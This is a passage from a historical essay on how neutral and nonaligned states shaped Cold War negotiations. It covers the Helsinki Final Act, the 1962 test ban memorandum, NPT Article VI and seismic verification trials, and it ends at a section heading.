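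This awkward position made Finland a suitable host. It had trade missions rather than embassies in both German states, so it could receive them at the same level. Edouard Brunner, a leading Swiss delegate, recalls the Soviets saying that this was why the invitation would come from Helsinki. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria could not easily have offered the two German states equal treatment.

The Finns also made it easy for governments to attend. One of their ambassadors made some fifty trips to other capitals in 1971 and 1972 to find out what each government would accept. The first meeting was then planned as a discussion among the ambassadors already posted to Helsinki, which the organisers called an "ambassadors' tea party". A government could take part without committing to a conference.

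Although Finland had designed a format that both blocs could use, it could not make them use it for three and a half years, because NATO wanted progress on Germany first. Hechenblaikner and Brait explain in *Freedom and Security* that this progress came with West Germany's 1970 treaties with its eastern neighbours, the four-power agreement on Berlin, and the 1972 treaty between the two German states. The preparatory talks opened in November 1972.

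### Consensus among thirty-five states

The preparatory talks, at the Dipoli conference centre outside Helsinki, lasted until June 1973 and produced an agenda and rules of procedure. Under the rules, every state would take part as a sovereign equal, outside the military alliances, and the chair would rotate daily. Decisions required consensus, meaning no delegation objected strongly enough to block them.

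Participants remember the origin of these rules differently. Brunner gives much of the credit to Romania, a Soviet ally that wanted to loosen Moscow's grip. Životić (2025) draws on Yugoslav archives in *Yugoslavia, the Helsinki Process, and the Challenges of Collective Security in Europe* and credits the neutral and nonaligned states, which did not want the blocs to outvote them. Both accounts could be true. Of the 35 states that eventually took part, fifteen belonged to NATO and seven to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Under majority voting, NATO would have needed only three more votes to win, so the Soviet side also had good reason to want a veto.

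Decisions at the talks required consensus, so a small country could contribute by finding wording that all 35 participating states could accept. The core of what became the neutral and nonaligned (N+N) group was neutral Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, along with nonaligned Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta. Liechtenstein usually joined them.

The blocs also argued over where to do the drafting. The Soviets favoured Helsinki, while most Western governments preferred Geneva, partly because they thought Finland was too exposed to Soviet influence. A transport strike then trapped delegates in Finland, which strengthened the case for Geneva. An Irish diplomat lobbied the Soviets until their delegate announced in a speech that Lenin had very good memories of Geneva. Helsinki hosted the opening meeting of foreign ministers in July 1973 and the closing summit, and Geneva hosted the two years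 of drafting between them.

In Geneva, delegates sorted their proposals into four "baskets". The first covered military measures and the principles of relations between states, the second covered economics, science and the environment, the third covered human contacts, information and culture, and the fourth covered what should happen after the conference. In *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*, published by the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, Yugoslav delegation member Vladimir Bilandzic describes how the drafting worked. If delegates could not agree on a phrase, they put it in brackets and moved on, and at one point there was more text inside the brackets than outside them. No part of the text was final until they had agreed on all of it.

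Most of the work happened in small drafting groups. According to Brunner, neutral delegates were the only chairs everyone would accept. The Finns could usually tell the others how far the Russians would go, and the Swiss could do the same for the West. Soviet delegates told him privately that they could not accept a proposal from NATO but could accept a similar one from the neutrals. So the neutral and nonaligned (N+N) group rewrote Western ideas in its own words. Polish and Hungarian diplomats, who wanted looser rules but could not ask for them, urged the neutrals to take the lead.

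### A clause on national laws

The dispute over the preamble to the third basket shows how this worked. Western governments wanted commitments to let families reunite, people travel and newspapers circulate. The Soviet Union would consider them only if the preamble said that all such cooperation must respect each state's laws. Western negotiators saw this as a loophole, because a government could refuse any exit visa by citing its own laws. Neither side would give way, and talks on the third basket stalled for months.

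The neutrals proposed moving the disputed phrase, a state's "right to determine its laws and regulations", to the first basket, under the principle of sovereign equality. The preamble to the third basket would say only that cooperation should respect the principles as a whole. The Soviet Union would get its phrase and a link to it from the text on human contacts. But the same link would also connect that text to the principle on human rights, and to another principle requiring states to observe international law and carry out the conference's provisions when exercising their right to make laws.

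Neither half was acceptable alone, so the N+N group offered them as a package. A Swiss report of 26 July 1974, listed in Dodis' *CSCE/Neutral and Non-Aligned*, presents the "package deal" as a way to unblock the third basket and names the determination of laws as one of its two main points. Životić credits the eight neutral and nonaligned states with ending the standoff. Both sides accepted the deal, and its wording remained in the Final Act, which the leaders of all 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975.

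This is probably the best evidence that neutral drafting mattered. The blocs had tried and failed to settle the matter themselves, and the solution depended on a sponsor whom neither side suspected of laying a trap. But the third basket's actual commitments on travel and information remained in dispute until the spring of 1975. Iloniemi says that the Soviet leadership then wanted to finish, and its delegates gave up positions without getting much in return. His account seems more credible because a Finnish diplomat might be expected to claim some of the credit for his own side, and he doesn't.

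The neutrals had less control over the passage that mattered most to Moscow. Eastern delegations wanted to declare Europe's borders unchangeable. West Germany and its allies wanted to allow changes by agreement, because the two German states might one day unite. According to Životić, Yugoslavia proposed ruling out change by force while allowing it by consent, and the conference adopted this with minor corrections. Yugoslavia had identified the likely compromise early, and the Final Act follows it, but the governments with the most at stake settled the wording. West Germany cared about every word of the sentence on peaceful change, including the commas, and Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, negotiated over it directly before the Americans put it forward in March 1975.

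Kissinger otherwise paid the conference little attention. Gaens quotes him as saying in 1974 that the delegates could write their document "in Swahili for all I care". Brunner thought the American delegation attended without really taking part, which gave the neutrals and the West Europeans more room. If Washington had cared about the third basket as much as it cared about missiles, it might well have negotiated that basket through Dobrynin too.

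### What the neutrals wanted for themselves

The N+N states had their own reasons for taking part. Switzerland wanted the conference to recognise neutrality, and the Final Act affirms a state's right to be neutral. The Swiss also wanted a system for settling disputes peacefully, but got little more than a promise of further expert meetings. They pushed hard for regular reviews of whether governments were keeping their commitments, partly because Switzerland was not in the United Nations and had few other places to discuss politics.

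Yugoslavia drafted compromise language on borders while it was disputing its own border with Italy near Trieste. It wanted the Final Act to rule out changing borders by force, so it was hardly a disinterested broker. It also pressed for provisions on the Mediterranean and on developing countries, in line with its role in the Non-Aligned Movement. When the conference chose Belgrade for its first review meeting, Yugoslavia gained prestige and a direct interest in keeping the process going.

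The consensus rule that made the neutrals useful also let any one of them stop the conference. In July 1975, when the rest of the text was ready, Malta blocked agreement for almost two days to get stronger language on the Mediterranean, and it won a compromise. At the Madrid meeting it tried again, this time asking for restrictions on the American fleet in the Mediterranean. Brunner recalls that the other delegations warned Malta they might go ahead without it.

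Human rights divided the group as well. Austria, Switzerland and Sweden wanted strong commitments, but Yugoslavia, a one-party state, could not go as far. The N+N states agreed more easily on military measures, at least at first. They argued that governments should announce large manoeuvres in advance, because the Warsaw Pact had used manoeuvres as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The two blocs preferred to keep military matters to themselves. Six of the N+N states submitted a joint proposal, and the Final Act included a modest version that called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

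### Two neutral drafts, at Belgrade and Madrid

The N+N group tried to write the concluding document at both the Belgrade (1977–78) and Madrid (1980–83) review meetings, so the two can be roughly compared.

At Belgrade, President Carter's delegation criticised Soviet treatment of dissidents and named individuals, which American negotiators had not done at the conference before. The Soviet Union refused to accept new commitments on human rights. On 1 February 1978 the neutral and nonaligned (N+N) states presented a working paper as a new basis for the final document, but the attempt failed. Dodis describes the paper as containing a comprehensive catalogue of substantial provisions. The document adopted in March recorded that the participants had not agreed on a number of proposals, arranged some expert meetings and set a date for the Madrid meeting.

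The Madrid meeting took place in much worse conditions. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The N+N group tabled a full draft in December 1981, days after Poland's government imposed martial law. When the Western foreign ministers arrived early in 1982 to condemn the move, Poland happened to be chairing and kept several of them from speaking. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland's foreign minister also criticised the Polish government and called for the conference to be suspended. The delegates then adjourned for several months. The N+N states submitted a revised draft in March 1983, which became the basis of the concluding document. The meeting closed that September, just after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

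The difference between Belgrade and Madrid is better explained by what the two sides had to trade than by skill or goodwill. The method was similar at both meetings, and relations between the superpowers were if anything worse in 1983. At Madrid, the Soviet Union wanted a conference on European disarmament, and the West could ask for human rights provisions in return. At Belgrade, neither side wanted anything enough to make concessions for it, and a neutral draft, which could only put a bargain into words, could not give them a reason to make one.

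The Madrid draft preserved a nearly complete text while the blocs were barely talking, and starting again in late 1982 would have been difficult. Hechenblaikner and Brait conclude that neither meeting was a success, but that the N+N states played a major part in keeping the process from coming to a standstill. But the last compromise at Madrid came from the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, who proposed the final changes to the neutral draft in June 1983. Spain had joined NATO a year earlier, so an aligned host could at least complete a text that the neutrals had begun.

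### Disarmament without the neutrals

The disarmament conference agreed on at Madrid met in Stockholm from 1984 to 1986. Delegates quarrelled over issues including whether inspectors should fly in neutral aircraft, but they produced stronger rules on announcing and observing manoeuvres. The next review meeting, in Vienna (1986–89), took up the harder question of cutting armies, on which the N+N group could not agree. In the Hechenblaikner and Brait volume, Kai Habel calls the neutrals' strategies on disarmament "divergent".

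Their armies help to explain why. Yugoslavia had long argued that all the participating states should join negotiations on troop numbers, so that the superpowers could not settle Europe's security between themselves. Switzerland, Sweden and Finland relied on calling up reservists in an emergency, so ceilings on troops or restrictions on mobilisation could have weakened their defences more than those of an alliance with large standing forces. A state protecting its own army in the negotiations is less convincing as a broker.

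The blocs settled the matter by leaving the neutrals out. The 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would negotiate cuts in conventional forces among themselves and keep the others informed, while all 35 states continued to discuss notification and observation. The talks among the 23 began in Vienna in March 1989 and led in November 1990 to a treaty with deep cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft.

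NATO and the Warsaw Pact had held earlier talks on reducing forces in central Europe, also in Vienna and also without neutral drafters. Those talks ran from 1973 until early 1989 and never produced an agreement. Nobody had asked neutral states to mediate them, and the new talks succeeded without neutral mediation. The new talks covered a wider area, but the host city and basic format were the same. The biggest change was that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, was willing to make large and unequal cuts. This favours the view that the superpowers' wishes mattered most.

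Neutral drafting could still be useful, despite the experience of these military talks. In 1974 both blocs wanted the conference to succeed but could not agree on a preamble, so willingness to compromise was not always enough. The neutrals seem to have helped most in cases like this, when both sides could accept the same outcome but not as the other's proposal. They could help much less when one side wanted no outcome at all, as at Belgrade, or when the superpowers cared enough to negotiate one themselves.

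## The eight nonaligned states in the test ban and non-proliferation talks

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating unsuccessfully over nuclear tests in Geneva since 1958, without mediators. In 1962 the superpowers let eight states from outside the two alliances join the talks. Within five weeks the eight had submitted a compromise that both sides agreed to work from, and the three nuclear powers then spent the spring arguing about what it meant. The records of that argument are unusually good and include a telegram in which the American delegation told Washington what it was really doing.

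### Eight new members

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962. An earlier committee of five NATO and five Warsaw Pact states had collapsed in 1960, when the communist members walked out. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe how the superpowers bargained over which states to add. Khrushchev proposed Ghana, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Western governments objected that five new members would create three equal groups, the structure Khrushchev wanted for international bodies generally. The final eight included India, Mexico and the United Arab Republic from his list. The others were Sweden and Brazil, added to suit the Americans, and Burma, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which were less anti-Western than Ghana and Indonesia.

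"Nonaligned" was a loose label for this group. Sweden was neutral, and Brazil and Mexico belonged to the inter-American defence treaty with the United States. But all eight had voted for a 1961 General Assembly resolution asking governments to stop testing while they negotiated a ban. Canada, a NATO member, had also voted for it, and sided with the eight so often that delegates jokingly called it the ninth nonaligned country.

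The eight nonaligned states sat on the committee, but the American and Soviet delegates ran it as permanent co-chairmen. On 21 March the committee assigned the test ban talks to a subcommittee of the three nuclear powers. The other members read the records of the subcommittee's meetings and commented in the full committee. An Indian government paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists the subcommittee among India's successful suggestions.

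Only Sweden had technical advisers attached to its delegation throughout, and it could consult the seismological station at Uppsala University. It had its own stake in the subject because Swedish politicians were still debating whether to build nuclear weapons. Sweden was the only one of the eight that forecasters of the time listed as a possible nuclear power.

### Earthquake or explosion

Both sides accepted that distant instruments could detect most atmospheric tests. Underground tests were harder to identify because even if seismographs picked up the shock of an explosion, it could look like a small earthquake. American officials maintained that the only certain proof was radioactive debris, which inspectors would have to collect at the site.

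In 1958 Eastern and Western scientists jointly recommended a network of international control posts. The talks built on their report for three years, until the Soviet Union abandoned it in November 1961. The new Soviet draft treaty relied on each country's own instruments to police a ban in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and would have suspended underground tests until governments agreed on general disarmament. It provided for no inspections, while the Western draft called for twelve to twenty a year. Soviet negotiators said that inspectors would be spies. In March 1962 the Western powers offered to confine most inspections to earthquake-prone parts of Siberia, but Moscow rejected the offer the same day.

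Neither side's technical case was as solid as it claimed. The Soviet Union pointed out that the United States had detected a Soviet underground test in February 1962, but one success did not show that every test would be identifiable. The Western powers proposed to drop an exemption for small underground tests, which they had previously thought too hard to monitor. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, said there had been no great advance in detecting such tests, but a day later Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the full committee that the change reflected better scientific knowledge. Several of the new members said they did not know whom to believe, so Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, came to Geneva with other American scientists to explain the evidence. In early April the Swedish delegate said he saw no marked difference between Swedish and American views.

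The eight were also short of time. Kennedy, in *Joint Statement With the United Kingdom*, had warned that American atmospheric tests would go ahead in late April unless Moscow accepted international verification. Some of the eight thought they should break off the conference if the tests took place.

### The memorandum of 16 April

India and Sweden led the effort to find a compromise, which their diplomats drafted with Ethiopia's. The full text, barely two pages long, appears in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). The opening paragraphs appeal to the nuclear powers to keep negotiating and note that they already agree on some points. The next three paragraphs contain the proposals.

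In paragraph 3, the eight said they thought governments could set up a monitoring system to detect tests "on a purely scientific and non-political basis", built on the observation posts that countries already had. Governments could select some of these posts, give them better instruments and agree on new posts where necessary. The proposal left out the international network that Moscow had rejected, but it did not specify who would run the new posts or where they would be.

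Paragraph 4 proposes an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries". The commission would process data from the posts and report on any explosion or suspicious event. Every party to the treaty would have to give the commission the facts it needed to establish what had happened. Most of the trouble came from the sentence saying that "the parties to the treaty could invite the Commission" to visit the site "pursuant to this obligation". The word "obligation" suggests that a government would have to let the scientists in, but "could invite" suggests that it might decline.

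Under paragraph 5, a commission that could not explain an event would tell the country concerned what needed clarifying. The two would consult on further steps, including "verification in loco" (on the spot), and the country would give "speedy and full co-operation". The commission would then send its assessment to all the parties, and each could decide whether to stay in the treaty. The commission would have no power to punish violators. The Indian and Swedish delegations had concluded that the only sanction against cheating was for the other side to resume testing. Swedish scientists also doubted that inspectors would often find debris.

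The document was deliberately vague about visits. According to Jacobson and Stein, an earlier draft stated the duty to accept inspection more clearly, but the Indian ambassador, Arthur Lall, insisted on making it vaguer. American officials thought he had made the document "less intelligent", while Lall thought he had moved it to a point equally far from both sides. Jacobson and Stein interviewed many American participants and apparently no Soviet ones, so their book covers Western irritation better than Soviet reactions to the text. But Lall also writes in his own account that he shaped the final version.

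### Two readings of one text

The Soviet government accepted the memorandum three days later as a basis for negotiation. It claimed that the eight had destroyed the Western "myth" that a ban needed an extensive system of international control. It also argued that the spirit of the proposals required everyone to stop testing during the talks, which would have halted the American series. The United States and Britain accepted the memorandum as "one of the bases" for talks, so that they could keep their own draft under consideration.

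At the subcommittee's next meeting the British delegate, Joseph Godber, said the memorandum contained the principles of a network of detection posts, an international body and international inspection. His Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, placed the memorandum halfway between the Western demand for twelve to twenty inspections and the Soviet offer of none. Godber denied that the Western draft was an extreme. He argues in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962) that the real opposite of the Soviet position was the scientists' report of 1958, under which every unexplained event would have been open to inspection. On that scale the Western quota was already a compromise. They spent much of the meeting on this because the choice of extremes affected which side the memorandum seemed closer to.

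On 3 May Tsarapkin said that under paragraph 4 inspectors could come if the country concerned invited them, and that paragraph 5 created no further duty because it referred back to paragraph 4. Dean replied that the two paragraphs together made visits obligatory. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962), he then said that the eight had not settled the commission's size, voting rules, staff or budget, or whether its scientists would speak for their governments. Dean wanted the scientists to do so, the nuclear powers to have seats, and no single member to be able to veto an inspection. His commission would have been much closer to the one in earlier Western plans than to the small panel of outside experts that the eight seemed to have in mind.

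On 29 May, Dean mocked the Soviet reading. A country that had just tested a bomb in secret, he said, would hardly send an "engraved invitation" to the site. This was a good argument against voluntary visits, but it did not prove that the eight had meant them to be compulsory. Both sides quoted selectively. Tsarapkin relied on "could invite" and Dean on "obligation", and the wording alone does not settle the question.

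In the same speech, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962), Dean acknowledged some differences from earlier Western plans. National posts would do part of the monitoring. The commission, rather than the rival nuclear power, would decide when to ask for an inspection, and it would have to consult the suspected country before one took place. If the United States had meant all of this, it would have given scientists from countries like India and Sweden considerable authority over a treaty central to its security.

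The United States probably did not mean all of this, at least not yet. Two weeks earlier, Dean's delegation had described its tactics in confidence in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. For a month it had tied nearly all its statements on the test ban to the eight states' memorandum, without giving up any part of the American position. It presented its comments as tentative explorations, "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". It had also turned the dispute into one over how to interpret the memorandum, which deterred the eight from explaining what they meant.

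The telegram is strong evidence that the memorandum constrained what American diplomats felt able to say. They could not reject it openly, and they advised Washington to make any new proposal look "at least superficially" related to it. They also worried that the Soviet Union might table a treaty draft supposedly based on the memorandum, which would have left them in a "difficult position". Tsarapkin did not do so that spring, because he refused to discuss other details until they accepted inspection by invitation. The Soviet Union therefore wasted most of the leverage that the eight had created.

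The eight could have said which reading was right. The day after they tabled their memorandum, American and British delegates put detailed questions to them, but the Ethiopian delegate eventually answered that it would have to speak for itself. According to Jacobson and Stein, the eight held back because they disagreed among themselves, some feared getting out of their technical depth, and all believed that siding with one bloc would end their usefulness. These were sensible reasons, but the mediators withdrew just as the dispute reached its decisive point.

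Ambiguity worked better in the Helsinki Final Act, where the clause on national laws let each side claim that its principle had prevailed and neither had to act on it immediately. An inspection clause has to settle whether a team of scientists may cross the border. If the wording leaves that open, both governments may be able to sign it, but it will only postpone the quarrel.

### A treaty without inspectors

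The United States resumed atmospheric testing in late April 1962, and the Soviet Union followed in August. The eight stayed at the conference. An Indian paper from that autumn, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, still described their plan as the only one both sides had accepted as a basis for negotiation, but reported no progress.

The Western position shifted that summer. On 27 August the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties, one for a complete ban and one that left out underground tests. By then, according to Jacobson and Stein, the Americans were ready to accept monitoring stations run by the host country's staff under international supervision, a position close to paragraph 3 of the memorandum. But American research had shown that distant seismographs worked better than expected, which gave the United States a technical reason to ask for less. The memorandum may have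 influenced how the Western powers presented the concession more than their decision to make it.

In November the General Assembly tried to combine the two approaches. It recommended that if there was no full agreement by the new year, the nuclear powers should ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and temporarily suspend underground tests while an international scientific commission helped identify suspicious events. The Office of the Historian records that the ten Soviet-bloc states voted against this paragraph. The United States and Britain opposed another, which called for all testing to stop by 1 January 1963. The resolution passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions.

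Meanwhile the superpowers had started to bargain over the number of inspections. In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Kennedy in a private letter that he could accept two or three a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number. By making the offer, Khrushchev conceded for a while that some inspections would be compulsory, a point the eight had left vague in their memorandum. There is little sign that the memorandum persuaded him.

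American, British and Soviet negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 after ten days of talks, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each party monitors the others with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors or commission. Khrushchev gave up his demand for a simultaneous halt to underground testing, and the Western powers gave up a complete ban. Both sides could go on developing weapons, and the public would no longer be exposed to the fallout that had caused most of the protest. Kennedy could also expect an easier vote in the Senate, where many members distrusted any complete ban that the Soviet Union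 might evade.

The outline of this bargain came from the nuclear powers, not the eight. President Eisenhower proposed a partial ban in 1959, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one for the atmosphere in September 1961, and the Soviet draft of November 1961 covered the same three places. In March 1962, Brazil's foreign minister and India's Krishna Menon recommended starting with a ban on such tests. This was good advice, but the nuclear powers already knew of the option and had been unwilling to leave underground testing unresolved.

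The memorandum therefore did little to bring about the treaty. The case that it kept the talks going is stronger. Dean complained that the subcommittee's first eight meetings had only repeated old debates, and after 16 April the delegates at least had a new text to discuss. The memorandum also gave the eight a reason not to walk out when the Americans tested. But neither superpower wanted the blame for ending the talks, and the three nuclear powers could easily have kept meeting without the memorandum. It seems safe to claim only that it made open refusal more embarrassing for about half a year. Sweden's interest in shared seismic data lasted longer and led to technical cooperation in later decades.

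### Demands of their own

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and the superpowers began to work on a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A test ban mainly restricted states that tested, but a non-proliferation treaty would require the eight themselves to renounce the weapons for good, so they had good reason to ask what they would get in return.

In a joint memorandum of September 1965, the eight states argued that non-proliferation was only a means to an end, and that governments should take steps to halt the nuclear arms race alongside it or soon afterwards. They then drafted General Assembly resolution 2028, which the Assembly adopted on 19 November 1965 by 93 votes to none. The resolution set out five principles for the treaty. It should have no loopholes through which anyone could spread nuclear weapons, contain "an acceptable balance of mutual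 responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. It should also include workable provisions to make it effective, and it should not interfere with regional treaties that kept nuclear weapons out altogether.

Both superpowers could vote for the principles because each could use part of them against the other. The Soviet Union, for example, could cite the principle about loopholes against NATO's plans to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany. But the principle of balance was aimed at both superpowers.

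The eight found it harder to act together once the drafting became specific. *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967), an Indian record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describes a private meeting of their deputies in Geneva in March 1967. Mexico's delegate, Tello, wanted a common position at once, because he thought nobody would be able to change the text after Washington and Moscow had agreed on it. Osman, of the United Arab Republic, refused, saying that the eight were not a bloc and should not look like "some sort of a super body". Mexico had hosted the signing of a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America a month earlier, and it also wanted the new treaty to protect such nuclear-free zones.

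Tello turned out to be too pessimistic. The identical drafts that the superpowers tabled in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September Mexico proposed a binding article that would commit the nuclear powers to negotiate a complete test ban, an end to weapons production and the elimination of their stockpiles. The superpowers added an article to their next draft, in January 1968, but kept only the duty to negotiate from Mexico's proposal. Sweden then got them to specify nuclear disarmament and to add that the arms race should end "at an early date". This became Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations on these matters "in good faith". The final text also protects regional treaties.

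The nonaligned states had more effect on the Non-Proliferation Treaty than on the test ban, and they achieved it by bargaining. The superpowers needed many non-nuclear governments to sign, so those governments could ask for concessions in return. States inside the alliances could do the same, and Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, also asked for a binding commitment to disarm. The resulting concession, Article VI, was fairly small, since it sets no deadline and lists no measures, but it gave non-nuclear states a legal text to cite against the nuclear powers for decades.

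India thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty fell short and refused to sign it. The treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the states that had tested before 1967, which included China but not India. It placed no limit on the weapons those states could build, and it offered India no firm guarantee against a Chinese nuclear attack. It also banned nuclear explosions for civil engineering, an option India wanted to keep. India could fairly say that the treaty did not meet the principles it had helped to write, but it was also protecting its own ability to build a bomb, and the two motives are difficult to separate.

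The concern about China went back to at least April 1962, when Lall appealed to the nuclear powers to stop testing and repeatedly warned that other countries would otherwise begin. Jacobson and Stein thought he plainly had China in mind. India therefore had its own stake in the talks even while it was drafting a compromise for others. So did Sweden, which gave up its own nuclear option and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In May 1974 India set off its own nuclear device underground, as allowed by the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it had signed.

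## Neutral scientists and laboratories as testers

The Partial Test Ban Treaty left open how to check for underground explosions. Over the next three decades, seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries designed a system that could do most of the checking from a distance. Swedes proposed the project and chaired it throughout. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted much of the design. Chemists in Sweden, Switzerland and Finland did comparable work on chemical weapons. This work may be the most durable thing neutral states produced during the Cold War, though it is less clear that the scientists had to be neutral.

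### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes and underground explosions send out several kinds of wave. Compression waves arrive first, then slower shear waves, then waves that travel along the surface. At a single station, the gap between the first two gives a rough distance to the source, and distances from three stations can locate it. For distant events, analysts rely mostly on when the first wave reached each of many stations. They guess the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, calculate when the wave should have arrived at each station, and adjust the guess until the errors are as small as possible. With four unknowns, they need at least four arrival times, preferably from stations in different directions. They must also work out which arrivals belong to the same event, which is difficult when dozens happen every day.

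Depth is the simplest clue to what caused a seismic event. Nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, so a deep event must be an earthquake. For shallow events, analysts compare the first waves with the surface waves. An explosion usually produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong first waves, because an explosion is a brief push outwards from a small space, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault that may be kilometres long.

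The comparison is harder for small events because background noise hides their surface waves. *Seismic event identification by negative evidence*, a study from Sweden's defence research institute, uses the absence of visible surface waves as a clue. If an earthquake of the same size should have produced them, the event was probably an explosion. On one set of North American events, this extended the method to events about half a magnitude smaller, with roughly a third of the ground motion.

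The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 considered a network of about 170 control posts on land. According to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, the network would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which Soviet experts put at 20 a year and American experts at 100. The later argument over inspection quotas was partly about these unidentified earthquakes.

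Governments with a stake in nuclear testing were not very reliable on the science of detecting it. After the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada in September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked it up no more than 400 kilometres away. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Console notes that this record contained many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so the correction was doubtful too. Other countries therefore had good reason to want their own instruments.

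### Hagfors and its Norwegian neighbour

Sweden built its main station in Värmland, in western Sweden. Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic, in *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, write that geologists searched the region in the 1960s and chose a site on uniform granite, which transmits faint signals well. The observatory began work in 1969 with instruments arranged in a triangle at Hagfors, Äppelbo and Stöllet. Analysts can work out a wave's direction from the slightly different times at which it reaches the three places. Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons, in *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks of the Novaya Zemlya*, write that the system recorded onto a loop of tape and printed a paper copy only when a signal set off a trigger. In October 1973 it recorded the aftershocks of a Soviet explosion of about four megatons in the Arctic, and few other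 short-period records of them survive.

The Hagfors station gave Swedish diplomats their own evidence about both superpowers' tests. But Norway, a NATO member, had a much larger instrument. Under a 1968 agreement, the United States paid to build and run an array of 22 groups of seismometers spread over 110 kilometres. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, attributes this to Washington's worry about Soviet tests and to Norwegian geology, which was good for recording them. In 2000 the array nevertheless became the first of 337 planned facilities to be certified for the global test ban network, in which Hagfors is an auxiliary station. Geology and funding evidently mattered more than neutrality in deciding where to put a good instrument.

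### Twenty years of trials

Neutrality seems to have mattered more for organising the scientists. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two researchers from the Swedish defence institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference, the successor to the Eighteen Nation committee, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) presents this as an attempt at partial progress while the superpowers disagreed over whether anyone could verify a full ban. The group was to specify a network of stations, communication links and data centres, which it could do without any government promising to stop testing.

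Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, and Dahlman led it from 1983 until its last meeting in 1996. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was secretary throughout. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session, in August 1976, but took part within a year. India and Egypt attended from the start.

The group planned to exchange two kinds of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full trace of the ground's movement, which a country would send on request. Foreign analysts could use the waveform to check the station's measurements, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

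The first of three large trials used only Level I data. It ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984, according to North and Basham's *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)* (1985). Participants sent their measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network, which weather services already used but the group had not used regularly before. The trial mainly tested whether countries could extract and send measurements in a common format. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and the next year the group agreed to a larger experiment.

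That second trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and covered 42 days of data. Thirty-four countries took part with 60 stations, according to the group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the signals and exchanged their results daily. The equipment mostly worked, but only about 40 per cent of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and 60 per cent by at least three. More than half of the reported arrivals could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in and around Europe, so the lists contained many European quarry blasts, while coverage of Africa and South America was thin. The group had not yet studied how to identify explosions in its data, a task it called crucial for governments.

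The centres had little political reason to disagree about ordinary earthquakes. The group blamed some of the problems on software, staffing and its own procedures. A single centre in Stockholm could easily have made many of the same mistakes, and they would have been harder to notice without the other three centres' lists.

For the third trial, the group nonetheless moved to one prototype centre, in Arlington, Virginia, with visiting scientists from many countries. Full operation began on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996) and continued until February 2000. More than 50 countries took part, and governments that had argued about access during the Cold War were now willing to send their data to a centre near Washington. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996) records that 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were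 sending data by May 1996. Analysts in Arlington eventually listed 99,212 events, or more than fifty a day.

### What passed into the test ban treaty

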